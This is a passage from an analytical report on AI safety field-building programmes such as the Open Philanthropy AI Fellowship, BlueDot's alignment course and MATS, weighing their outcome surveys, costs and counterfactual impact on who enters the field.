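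The broader aim is hard to evaluate because almost any career can look like a success. Brown and Gomez may think about long-term risk more than they otherwise would, but we can't tell from their jobs. Open Philanthropy could have tested this by interviewing fellows several years later, along with applicants who narrowly missed a place. With more than 1,100 applications, it would have had plenty of these to choose from. It could have asked both groups what research they had turned down, what they had taught their students, and whether they had ever changed a decision because of AI's long-term effects. Without a comparison like this, the effects of the gatherings are the hardest to see, though the gatherings are the part of the programme most likely to have changed people's minds.

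### Paying people who make AI more capable

Brown, Janner and Gomez have helped to make AI more capable or more widely used. Someone who thinks that faster progress makes a disaster more likely could object that Open Philanthropy spent money meant to reduce AI risk on people who increased it. If each award cost the average for its class, the three came to about $650,000.

Open Philanthropy could have foreseen this. It described Gomez's work on very large networks when it announced his award, and it knew that Coleman wanted to make advanced models cheaper and that Davis hoped AI would accelerate technology. It chose them anyway, presumably because it thought their ability and interest in the long term mattered more than their current projects.

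The Fellowship's best defence is that Gomez and Brown would have done the same work without its money. Gomez was already working at Google Brain, and Brown had already beaten the world's best poker players with an AI, so the award probably didn't speed up either of them by much. But if that means the Fellowship deserves little blame for their work, it also deserves little credit for Hendrycks's, since he was already on his way to a career in AI safety.

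However, companies were spending far more on making AI capable than anybody was spending on safety, so one extra researcher made a bigger proportional difference to safety. A programme that created one new safety researcher and one new capabilities researcher might therefore still have been worthwhile. This argument is less convincing for somebody like Brown, who helped find a new way to improve models, than for an average engineer.

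Open Philanthropy could have required fellows to work on safety. That would have avoided most of the objection, but it would have made the award less attractive to strong students who were only curious about the subject, and they were the people for whom the Fellowship was most likely to make a difference.

### Safety-minded students at other universities

The forum post that Olsson answered was about a different group, PhD students who already intended to work on AI safety. Its author thought funders should offer them scholarships even if they hadn't won one of the few prestigious awards. Funders already supported several similar groups, such as doctoral students at the Future of Humanity Institute and independent researchers with grants from Paul Christiano. The author thought that safety-minded PhD students around the world were on average not much weaker than these groups, and that students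 with their own funding could choose better supervisors and work more freely.

Olsson pointed out that the comparison was flawed because a large group can be much weaker on average than a selected group within it. The author therefore set the Open Philanthropy fellows aside and compared the rest. The author thought safety-minded students at universities ranked roughly 10th to 30th in the world, such as Toronto and the Australian National University, were about as good as the others whom funders supported. Christiano's grantees seemed more committed to safety but had fewer qualifications and less supervision, and there were only three of them.

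That was a personal impression, and the author had also offered to limit the scholarships to students at top-ten universities, to address the worry that the people still looking for money would mostly be those other funders had rejected. But this would have excluded many of the students at universities ranked 10th to 30th whom the author was now defending. At least one Toronto student, Choi, won the Fellowship itself.

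Another commenter doubted that a lack of money was the problem. Good candidates in machine learning rarely went without funding, as far as this person knew, and even students who brought their own money usually had to work on something their supervisor cared about. The commenter suspected that the Fellowship was mostly meant to buy prestige for AI safety by connecting it with highly regarded researchers.

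The author, writing as anon a, replied that students could choose supervisors who were already interested in safety, and that with at most three scholarships a year, the proposal needed only a few good students without funding. The author also thought that PhD students needed less supervision than independent researchers, produced work that other academics would respect, and were more likely to stay in AI safety. Reading roughly 100 applications a year would take a funder little time compared with the five years of research each student might do.

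The author's strongest argument is about counterfactual impact. A scholarship makes the most difference to someone who would otherwise leave the field or take a job to pay the rent, and the Fellowship's selection process favoured people with plenty of other options. But if most applicants for such scholarships have failed to get funding elsewhere, fewer of them may go on to do good research. Neither side had figures on how many capable safety students lacked money, so they couldn't settle this.

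Open Philanthropy had already made awards of this kind on a small scale. In 2018, it gave two AI researchers outside the Fellowship scholarships totaling about $159,000 over two years. It said the money was part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". This purpose was close to the idea in the post, and Open Philanthropy stated it much more directly than it stated the Fellowship's purpose. Each scholarship cost about $40,000 a year, less than a fellow received even when tuition is not counted.

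### The last class

The 2022 class was the largest, with 11 fellows. Open Philanthropy put its total funding at about $1.84 million and described the selection criteria in the same words as before. Seven of the 11 said they wanted to align AI with human values, preferences or reasoning, compared with three of the 30 in the four earlier classes. The word "align" had become more fashionable by then, so some of this may be a change in how students described their work. Still, several of these fellows were clearly safety researchers. One was Lauro Langosco, who had studied goal misgeneralisation with his team at AI Safety Camp, so a count of participants across all the programmes could include him twice.

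Part of the change came from outside Open Philanthropy. Five of the 11 also held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute, and the two funders split their cost equally. This probably also explains why the class average was only $167,000. If the $1.84 million is just Open Philanthropy's share, that sum covered the equivalent of eight and a half full awards of about $216,000 each.

The Future of Life Institute named its fellowship after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It is for PhD students who plan to work on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe, including current students who couldn't otherwise afford to. So by 2022 there was a programme for roughly the people the forum post had proposed supporting, and some of its fellows were also Open Philanthropy fellows.

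The Fellowship seems to have ended with that class. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed awards for every year from 2018 to 2022 and none since. It doesn't appear to have announced the closure or given a reason. The overlap with the Future of Life Institute may have made a separate award less necessary. Dewey had handled the earlier rounds and Bergal had advertised the final one, but neither this staff change nor the overlap is enough to explain the decision.

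The Future of Life Institute continued its own fellowship for longer, and closed its most recent round in November 2025. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders what the programme should do.

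## The courses and mentoring programmes that began in 2021

In 2021, organisers in Cambridge, England, started an online reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. It accepted well over half of its applicants, compared with fewer than 3% for the Fellowship. By the end of the year, a group at Stanford was recruiting from the course for a new mentoring programme, MATS. Together, the two programmes have since reached thousands of people.

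### A reading group with a syllabus

In late 2020, Cambridge had one regular event for people interested in AI safety, a meeting to discuss a paper or blog post. Regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers often came once and didn't return. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a set of readings in a sensible order. From January to March 2021, he and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, tried the readings out on ten leaders of local AI safety groups, who could then teach them to others.

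Effective Altruism Cambridge expected about 50 applicants for the summer round. About 260 applied, possibly because so many people were stuck at home in lockdowns, and 168 got places. Beginners started with a talk on machine learning. For the next seven weeks, participants did about two hours of reading a week and met online in groups of about five, where a facilitator led a 90-minute discussion. They could then spend about ten hours on a project of their own.

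The format came from the introductory seminars that effective altruism groups already ran. It needed much less from experts than the Camp did. Facilitators had to know the readings and keep a conversation going, but didn't have to supervise research. Only four of the 28 facilitators had a machine learning doctorate or professional experience in the subject.

About 120 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. The 83 who returned a feedback form reported, on average, a 10% rise in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety. They gave both the "before" and "after" figures at the end of the course, which removed an applicant's temptation to exaggerate but relied on them accurately remembering what they had thought months earlier. One participant, who had been considering AI safety for five years, decided against it. This counts as a failure in a gross total, although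 it may have been good for the participant.

### What became of the 2022 class

The next round began in January 2022. Later that year the team behind the course set up BlueDot Impact to work on courses full time.

BlueDot Impact later investigated what happened to the people in the 2022 alignment course. The course had received 450 applications and offered 342 places, and it cost roughly £440 per student, or £150,000 in all. From the application forms and CVs, staff judged that 18 people were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. In January 2024 they sent out a survey and also searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs. They found 123 people working on AI safety more or less full time.

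| Situation | People | Share of 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety in 2022 | 18 | 5% |
| Entered later, and had wanted to when they applied | 85 | 25% |
| Entered later, with no such plan when they applied | 20 | 6% |
| Not working on AI safety in 2024 | 219 | 64% |

The 105 who entered the field make up 31% of the class. (BlueDot gives the share for all 123 as 37%, but the correct figure is 36%.) Most of the 105 had already wanted this career, while the other 20 had planned to do something else or had no career plan.

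Those 20 are 6% of the whole class. BlueDot doesn't say how many people in the class had no prior interest in AI safety. There were at most 239, since 18 people were already in the field and another 85 wanted to be, so at least 8% of those with no prior interest entered the field. If there were only 100 of them, the rate would be 20%. The 6% is better understood as an upper limit on the share of the class whom the course both interested in AI safety and brought into the field.

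Neither the 31% nor the 6% figure measures the course's counterfactual effect. BlueDot thought that most of the 20 would be doing something else if they hadn't taken the course, though in its conclusion it claimed this of all 20. Public interest in AI also rose sharply between their applications and the survey, and could have drawn some of them in without BlueDot's help.

The 85 are harder to classify. BlueDot claims only that it got them into useful jobs sooner and made them better at those jobs, but many people who want a career never get it. If a fifth of the 85 would have given up without the course, the counterfactual count rises by 17, almost as many as BlueDot claims for the uninterested group. So the true number could be higher or lower than 20. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers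 can never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

BlueDot also had no reliable attendance records. The 342 are people who received an offer, and if attendance was similar to the previous summer's, about 100 of them missed more than a quarter of the discussions. Some of the 123 may have done very little of the course.

BlueDot could have used the 108 applicants it turned down as a comparison group, looking them up in the same way as the people it accepted. The comparison would have overstated the course's effect, because an organiser who accepts three-quarters of applicants mostly rejects weak ones, but it would have given some idea of how many people enter the field without a place on the course.

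Even so, the course cost only about £1,400 for each person who entered the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20. BlueDot Impact has since grown, and reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people. It now advertises that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. This figure can't be compared directly with the 31%, because its courses have also covered governance and biosecurity.

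### From the reading list to a research project

People who finished the course had an overview of the field but no obvious next step. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) designed MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, to take them from a reading group to a job.

SERI found its first candidates by asking the course's facilitators who had impressed them. After an interview, candidates did a six-week paid trial at ten hours a week. They worked through a reading list from Hubinger, the only mentor, and each wrote a piece explaining and extending an existing piece of research. Hubinger used these write-ups to decide who would go on to two months of original research on problems he had chosen.

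SERI had at least six mentors for the second round, in summer 2022, and each set their own questions for applicants. Successful applicants read about a research agenda for four weeks, spent two weeks on a short project with a mentor, and, if that went well, did eight weeks of full-time research in Berkeley. They received $6,000 for the first two stages and $16,000 at the end, with all expenses paid.

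SERI considered mentors' time the main constraint and would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. The Camp had responded to the same shortage by having teams work mostly without experts. MATS instead built its programme around experts, who could choose their scholars and leave whenever they liked. Like AIRCS, it brought newcomers and researchers together in person near San Francisco, but for two months rather than four days.

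SERI believed that many people who could become good researchers were held back by ordinary problems, such as a lack of money, contacts or willingness to take risks. One commenter pointed out that the programme itself might put off cautious people, because a student who failed the two-week project could lose the whole summer. The commenter suggested letting scholars try several mentors, as some doctoral programmes do.

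Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round of MATS, about $1 million for the second (*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*) and another $1.5 million for the third. The fourth round, in summer 2023, had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, according to MATS. By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for roughly 120 places, and MATS (2026) announced a move to three rounds a year.

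AI companies now run similar programmes. OpenAI's fellowship for outside researchers was due to run from September 2026 to February 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four rounds, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control (keeping a system safe even if it has the wrong goals). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS gave the combined figure, 78%, near the top of its report.

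Only 46% of alumni replied, which implies that there were about 157 in total. About 56 of those who replied, or 78%, said they were working on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't reply were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left the field are less likely to reply. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to be working on alignment as those who did, the share would be 57%.

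"Independent research" also covered both well-funded projects and work people did while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years, found short grants too stressful and had begun to doubt whether carrying on was worthwhile.

A smaller follow-up shows more clearly how hard the job search could be. MATS let 36 scholars from its fifth round continue their research for another four months in 2024, and contacted 18 of them about five months after that. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety work and three had no paid position. Several had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. MATS had selected these scholars twice, so an average scholar might have found the job search harder.

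One of the 72 survey respondents said they worked on AI capabilities. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected the figure to 1.4% after finding that it had included people who finished the programme too late or answered after the cut-off. It also disclosed two late replies from alumni of the first four rounds who worked on capabilities. Including them raises the share to about 4%.

In a survey MATS ran about its own effect, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Of the respondents, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. The second figure is hard to use because it combines those two answers, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance.

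In summer 2023, MATS asked scholars what they might otherwise have done that summer, allowing more than one answer. Half chose independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% working at a technology company. Many would therefore have spent at least part of the summer on AI safety anyway, though probably with less help, which suggests the programme sped up more careers than it redirected.

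MATS may have mattered most for people who started organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, believes Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. He says on the MATS website that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the programme let them see each other's work before they committed to anything. A count of jobs would record him as one person, even though Apollo went on to employ many others.

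MATS said in a 2026 recruitment notice that it had trained more than 500 people. Of those who finished before 2025, it reported that 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded a safety start-up. "AI safety or security" is a broader category than the 2024 survey used, so comparing the 80% with the survey's figure doesn't show whether alumni are doing better or worse than before.

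MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. According to an analysis of the results, successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the answers give an upper limit on the programme's impact. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV or a reference may not add anyone to the field, because it can help someone get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have got.

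### The careers of 647 fellows

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* uses LinkedIn profiles, which avoids the problem of people not answering surveys. It covers 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships in AI safety or governance, including 218 from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety.

Clay advised readers to treat this as a rough indication. He had used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted, without a formal definition. The dataset included some people who were still on a fellowship. It also left out anyone who hadn't listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who move to another field have less reason to list one. When a commenter asked about the leading AI companies, Clay estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at one but not on its safety teams.

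Clay's data on repeat fellowships is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what counts as safety work. He found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. He thought this looked inefficient, since the programmes were supposed to lead straight to jobs. A commenter replied that some people need six months of support instead of three. Either way, several programmes can claim the same person. For example, nine people had gone directly between MATS and the Camp.

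### Applicants who just missed a place

Clay left the counterfactual question open and asked for help with it. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, checked what 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the Camp, had published. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group.

In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argued that people this motivated would probably have found their way into the field anyway. The result is good evidence that these alumni didn't need the money, but weaker evidence that they didn't need MATS, because someone willing to work for free with a good mentor might still have no way of finding one alone.

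She proposed comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so a difference in their later careers would mostly be due to the programme. If 70% of those just above the line and 50% of those just below it were working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme would have raised the share by about 20 percentage points. Most programmes are too small to give a clear answer on their own, so she suggested combining their data.

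Some commenters objected that this would miss the people who matter most. One, who had worked on selection for another training programme, said that its organisers run it mainly for the best three participants, who are well above the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make a bigger difference to those near the cut-off. That is plausible for getting a first job, but less so for starting an organisation like Apollo, whose founders needed to meet.

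Ryan Kidd of MATS said its main aim was to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and that MATS didn't need to be the only reason they got there. He opposed another commenter's suggestion to choose scholars at random, because mentors are volunteers who insist on picking the best people. He also thought there might be only a few years left before AGI. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her study wouldn't change who got in, since it would use applications that MATS had already judged. The study could also test Kidd's claim about speed by measuring how long each group took to find a first job.

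## How many participants went on to work on AI safety

Nobody has published a full list of where participants went after any of the four programmes, so any total has to come from partial records. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy also asked people who already did AI safety work, or seemed likely to, what had led them to it.

### The programmes side by side

The table compares the four programmes with the 2022 alignment course and the first four rounds of MATS. A blank means no figure was published and there is too little information to calculate one. Some organisers counted jobs in AI safety without defining the term. Their counts are in the broad column, because anyone who fits the strict definition also fits the broad one.

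| Programme | Places | Prior commitment | Cost per place | Outcome record | Strict count | Broad count | Counterfactual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours advising | about 200 in 2019 | Varied, often interested in a priority path | just under $1,200 | Staff ratings, all causes together | | | at most about 31 recorded in 2017–2018 |
| AIRCS | about 240 | Varied, from the curious to MIRI applicants | | Organisers' count, August 2019 | | 8 | about 4 |
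| The Camp, editions 1–5 | 121 | Already wanted to try safety research | €547–750 in person, about $465 online | Organisers' list of positions, all editions | | | at least 2, first edition only |
| The Fellowship, 2018–2021 | 30 | 19 already did research within the broad definition | $229,000 | Ten careers traced | 2–22 | 5–25 | |
| Alignment course, 2022 | 342 | 103 already in the field or planning to be | £440 | Survey and web search, 2024 | | 123 | 20, by BlueDot's reckoning |
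| MATS, first four rounds | about 157 | Chosen for research promise | | Survey, 46% replied | 56–141 | | |

Ranking the programmes by success rate would mostly show which ones accepted people who were already committed. The rate would be about 4% for AIRCS, because there had been about 200 places when CFAR counted the eight jobs. It would be 36% for the alignment course and anywhere from 17% to 83% for the Fellowship. But 103 people on the course already worked in the field or planned to. Of the other 239, 20 entered it, which is about 8% and much closer to the rate for AIRCS. We can't make the same adjustment for AIRCS, because nobody has published how many of its eight had applied to MIRI before they came.

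The organisers also counted different outcomes, at different intervals after their programmes. CFAR counted only new full-time jobs, at most 18 months after the workshop. BlueDot counted anyone working more or less full time on AI safety two years after the course, including those already doing so when they applied. The title of *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) therefore gives a rise, from 5% at application to 37%. Some participants in the Fellowship have had eight years to develop their careers.

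The costs are also hard to compare. The Camp's figures leave out the organisers' unpaid time. The advising figure includes a share of website and management costs, while the Fellowship's covers several years of tuition and living expenses, much of which a university might otherwise have paid. Because costs and success rates are both defined differently for each programme, dividing one by the other would not give a funder comparable figures.

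### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy ran its first survey between September and November 2020 to help it decide what to fund, and 217 people replied (Rose, 2021, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*). Many worked on AI, others worked on biosecurity or on expanding the effective altruism movement, and a large group had not settled on a field. About 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. The respondents were much more involved in effective altruism than people who answered the movement's own open survey that year.

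The survey was open only to people who were invited. Open Philanthropy staff asked well-connected people in each field to act as advisers and recommend others whose careers had come to look especially valuable since mid-2017. Staff suggested that advisers recommend someone only if they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent that person from being permanently shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about. Leaders of several of these organisations, including 80,000 Hours, MIRI and CFAR, had also commented on the survey's design.

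The survey took most people about three hours, and Open Philanthropy paid each respondent $200. Almost 90% of the 242 people it invited replied, so missing replies matter much less here than in the MATS survey. The larger bias comes from who was invited. A programme was more likely to appear in the results if its alumni knew Open Philanthropy's advisers. This probably favoured CFAR and MIRI, in Berkeley, over the Camp, whose volunteers held its early editions in Europe.

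Staff measured influence in four ways:

- Respondents listed whatever had increased the good they expected to do, then chose the four most important items. They gave 867 answers, which ranged from organisations to "my mom".
- Staff counted how many people had mentioned each influence anywhere in their longer lists.
- Respondents rated 34 organisations, authors' works and meeting places. "Helped me a lot" was worth 10 points, "helped" 3 and "slightly helped" 1, with the same numbers below zero for hindrance.
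- Respondents chose the three most helpful of those 34.

Staff also gave each respondent a weight, *w*, which was their best guess at the value of that person's career. If *v* is the number of points a respondent gave an influence, then

score = sum of *w* × *v* for that influence ÷ sum of *w* × *v* for all influences

A single respondent with a weight of 50 therefore counted as much as five with a weight of 10. Open Philanthropy stressed how uncertain the weights were. People who had been in their field longer tended to get higher weights. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees had high weights and tended to say it had helped them.

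### What respondents named in 2020

80,000 Hours was among the few influences that did well on most of the measures. The others were the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. CFAR, OpenAI and the forum LessWrong were in a second group, which did well on some measures and much less well on others. Rose did not put MIRI or the Camp in either group.

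AIRCS didn't get its own score. When a respondent named it, Open Philanthropy staff split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Anna Salamon had recommended. Open Philanthropy attributed CFAR's result partly to its main workshops and partly to AIRCS and a summer programme CFAR ran with MIRI. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed CFAR among their top four factors, which still placed it fourth on the unweighted version of that measure. Some of them had been to CFAR's other workshops, so probably only a handful were thinking of AIRCS.

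The result for 80,000 Hours has a similar problem. It covers the website as well as the advisers, because staff combined "finding 80K online" with the coaching. When someone named the coaching, they usually gave half the credit to the individual coach.

The survey also can't show that the Camp had no influence. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, because it worried that readers would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly, and it didn't adjust the scores for size or cost. The survey's timing also disadvantaged programmes that began in 2018. Rose thought most of the influence that people reported dated from 2015 to 2018, since newcomers usually took several years to become known to the advisers. Open Philanthropy found that the median year in which respondents first came across effective altruism or related ideas was 2015. AIRCS, the Camp and the Fellowship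 therefore can't have introduced many of these people to the subject, though they could still have helped them get a job in it.

### The 2023 survey

Asya Bergal, who works on capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, published results from a similar survey of 329 people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents again named their four most important influences without choosing from a list. These are some of the common answers:

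| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The published list doesn't include AIRCS, the Camp, MIRI, CFAR or the Fellowship, although a fellow might have answered "Open Philanthropy". The least common answers in the list came from five people each, so it's likely that no more than four people named AIRCS and no more than four named the Camp.

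Bergal also reported that 60% of respondents had named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. Each person had four chances to name one, so this figure does not show that most of the field owed its careers to the team's grants. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being something the team funded, 59% of people (1 − 0.8⁴) would have named at least one. The figure is therefore compatible with four-fifths of the influences having nothing to do with the team's grants.

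It also doesn't mean that 60% would have done something else without the grants. Respondents chose what had mattered most, and someone with four important influences could still have ended up in the same job if any one of them had been missing.

Bergal warned that her team had found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that did capacity building. Someone recruited to the survey through a university group is more likely to name such a group as an influence. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, and many worked in a field where Open Philanthropy was the largest funder. Bergal also said the survey mainly captured what had influenced people between 2020 and 2022.

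The timing of the two surveys put AIRCS at a particular disadvantage. It ran from early 2018 to early 2020, so most of its workshops came too late to have much effect on the 2020 results and too early for the 2023 survey. Timing explains less of the Camp's weak results, since it held three editions between 2020 and 2022.

### Why small programmes barely show up

Those three editions of the Camp had 91 participants. Suppose a third of them, about 30 people, were working on AI safety by 2023, and the survey reached one in five of those. If half of the six people it reached put the Camp among their top four influences, three people would have named it, too few for the published list. These proportions are invented, but the Camp would have to do very well to make the list with a sample of this size.

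The alignment course had offered 510 places by the end of its 2022 round, and BlueDot later found 123 people from that round working on AI safety. But only five of the survey's 329 respondents named the online course. The survey doesn't show whether the course had mattered less to its alumni than BlueDot thought, whether few of them were reached, or whether they gave more credit to whatever had made them apply.

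80,000 Hours, by contrast, had an advantage because far more people read its website than spoke to an adviser, and any of those readers could remember it as an influence. In its own records for 2017 and 2018, advising was the most important factor in 31 of 94 reports of a substantial career change. If the same share of the 66 people who mentioned 80,000 Hours in 2023 were thinking of advising, that would be about 22 people, or 7% of respondents. This is a rough guess, but it is more than three times the number who named MATS.

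Large, general programmes may therefore look better than they should, especially compared with something as cheap as the Camp. A funder choosing between them would need to know how many good careers another $100,000 would produce in each, which neither survey measured.

### What people remember

The 2020 survey accidentally tested how reliable people's answers were. Respondents first named the four most important factors in their lives, then chose the three most helpful items from Open Philanthropy's list of 34. Anyone who had named an item from the list as one of their four factors should have chosen it before any item they had not named. In a sample of 50 responses that staff checked, about 20% of people passed over an organisation, author or group they had named and chose one they had not.

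Showing respondents a list of possible influences also changed their answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people saw the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered from memory. Its staff suggested largely ignoring its high score, partly because respondents might have been crediting it with funding the other organisations. Local effective altruism groups ranked higher when people answered from memory, coming first or tying for first with 80,000 Hours, than when people saw the list, where they came fourth or seventh. Staff suspected that some respondents, when asked whether an organisation had helped them, answered the easier question of whether they liked it.

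Asking people for the whole story helps, but it doesn't show how much each part mattered. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal at length how he got into AI safety. He read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, at 14, went to a summer programme at 17 or 18, and then joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He expected to go into finance. In his second year he spoke to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, who persuaded him to stop waiting until he was certain about AI safety and introduced him to people working on it. He already knew some of them but had lacked the initiative to get in touch.

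Nanda finished his degree in 2020. The pandemic made a master's degree unappealing, and he almost accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, before deciding to spend a year on three AI safety internships instead. Anthropic then offered him a job. 80,000 Hours probably helped him, and the introductions were the kind of help its advisers were supposed to provide. But he could still have become a trader after the call, and he might have found the internships through his friends without it. Nanda himself can't know what he would have done without the adviser, so even a careful interview leaves the effect of the call uncertain.

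The surveys also missed people for whom a programme had gone badly. Rose called the 2020 results mainly "data about success stories", since people who had given up on this work wouldn't have been invited to respond. In an appendix about possible harms, Asya Bergal listed putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic and helping people who go on to make the field worse. She thought the benefits had been much larger, but a survey of people who stayed in the field provides very little evidence about that.

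### Six alumni at Apollo Research

Another problem with the programmes' own counts is that several of them can include the same person. The Camp's organisers count six alumni at Apollo Research, including two co-founders not named in the count. Apollo tests AI models for deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. It announced its launch in May 2023 (Apollo Research, 2023).

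Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, is almost certainly one of the two. For a project at the 2022 camp, he and Eric Landgrebe asked about 1,000 Americans how society should settle moral disagreements. In Manifund's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a donor who had mentored Hobbhahn describes him as a co-founder of Apollo. The other may be Lee Sharkey. According to Apollo Research, he worked with the Camp team that studied goal misgeneralisation and later advised on Apollo's interpretability research.

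Hobbhahn didn't mention the Camp when Bergal asked what had mattered most in his career. Someone had given him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015, and he took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He said it removed his worries about whether safety research was financially responsible, and that he was encouraged that somebody would risk money on him. He again said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, which he attended in early 2023, because the program gave him time to develop his plans and find his first team members. He also credited people in the San Francisco area who had urged him to try, and the donors who provided the starting money.

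The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers now present Apollo as an outcome of their $30,103 grant, on the website of a fund run by the same team (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, *Marius Hobbhahn*). Open Philanthropy could also claim credit, since it gave Apollo about $1.5 million for start-up costs in June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*).

The Camp's organisers were right to include Hobbhahn in a gross count, because he took part and now works on AI safety. MATS can include him too, but anyone who adds the two totals will count him twice. The same is true of others who went through several programmes. Christopher Clay found that about a fifth of fellows had done more than one, which suggests such cases aren't rare.

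Hobbhahn may not belong in either programme's count of people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. He had been preparing for this career for years before the Camp, so he would probably have entered the field without the Camp or MATS. In his case, the main effect of MATS was probably the founding of Apollo, which a count of individuals leaves out.

The Camp may have helped him even though he didn't mention it. The grantmakers cited his published research as a reason for funding him, and his work at the Camp earlier that year may have helped him publish. He may have forgotten the Camp, or thought it less important than what came afterwards. Another of the six, who had worked on why neural networks develop separate parts, said the Camp got them into the field, but the organisers counted both people equally.

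One way to avoid double counting is to divide the credit, as Open Philanthropy did when someone named AIRCS. Hobbhahn could count as a third of a person each for the Camp, the grant and MATS. The totals would then add up, but a funder couldn't use them to predict what would happen if it stopped supporting one of the three. The Camp and MATS would get equal credit even if Apollo depended entirely on MATS and Hobbhahn would have done the same without the Camp.

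### A range for the four programmes

At least 16 people who took part in AIRCS, the Fellowship or the Camp's first five editions later worked on AI safety in the broad sense: eight reported by CFAR, the five fellows traced earlier, and Joar Skalse, Adam Shimi and Lauro Langosco from the Camp. Adding three people advised by 80,000 Hours (Cullen, the physicist Zac Kenton and Nanda) makes 19, provided none of them is among the eight, whom CFAR did not name.

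The true number is surely much higher, because the 16 include only people who are easy to identify. A plausible range for the three programmes whose size is known might look like this:

| Programme | People | Assumed share in AI safety | Gross count, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRCS | about 200 | 10–30% | 20–60 |
| The Camp, editions 1–5 | 121 | 20–50% | 24–60 |
| The Fellowship | 30 | one-third to two-thirds | 10–20 |
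| Total | about 350 | | 54–140 |

These shares are judgements. For AIRCS, the range starts well above CFAR's 4% because many participants had attended only recently when CFAR counted. The Camp's range includes the 36% that BlueDot found by looking people up. The upper figure for the Fellowship is close to the number who were already doing such research when Open Philanthropy chose them. The total would be a little lower if some people took part in more than one programme. It would also be lower on the strict definition, but there is too little information about the aims of people's work to say by how much.

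The total excludes advising because 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many of the people it advised were considering AI safety. It advised more people in 2019 alone than the Camp admitted across five editions, so including them could easily double the total or hardly change it.

The number of people who entered the field because of the programmes is much more uncertain. Half of CFAR's eight gave AIRCS substantial credit, but Ajeya Cotra found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect by a factor of two when it relied on similar claims. About a fifth of the people who entered the field after the 2022 alignment course hadn't been planning to. If between a tenth and a half of the 54–140 people owed their careers in AI safety to one of the three programmes, the number would be between 5 and 70. Nothing published justifies a narrower range, because nobody has compared the participants with similar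 people who didn't take part.

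## Whether the programmes kept people entering the field while public attention was low

Between five and 70 people may owe their careers in AI safety to AIRCS, the Camp or the Fellowship. Their entry would matter more if hardly anybody else was joining the field at the time. One argument for the programmes is that public interest in AI risk surged in 2014–2015, faded, and returned in 2022–2023, and that the programmes kept bringing new people into the field in between. That argument depends on whether interest did fade and whether the programmes ran throughout the gap.

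### Downs's cycle

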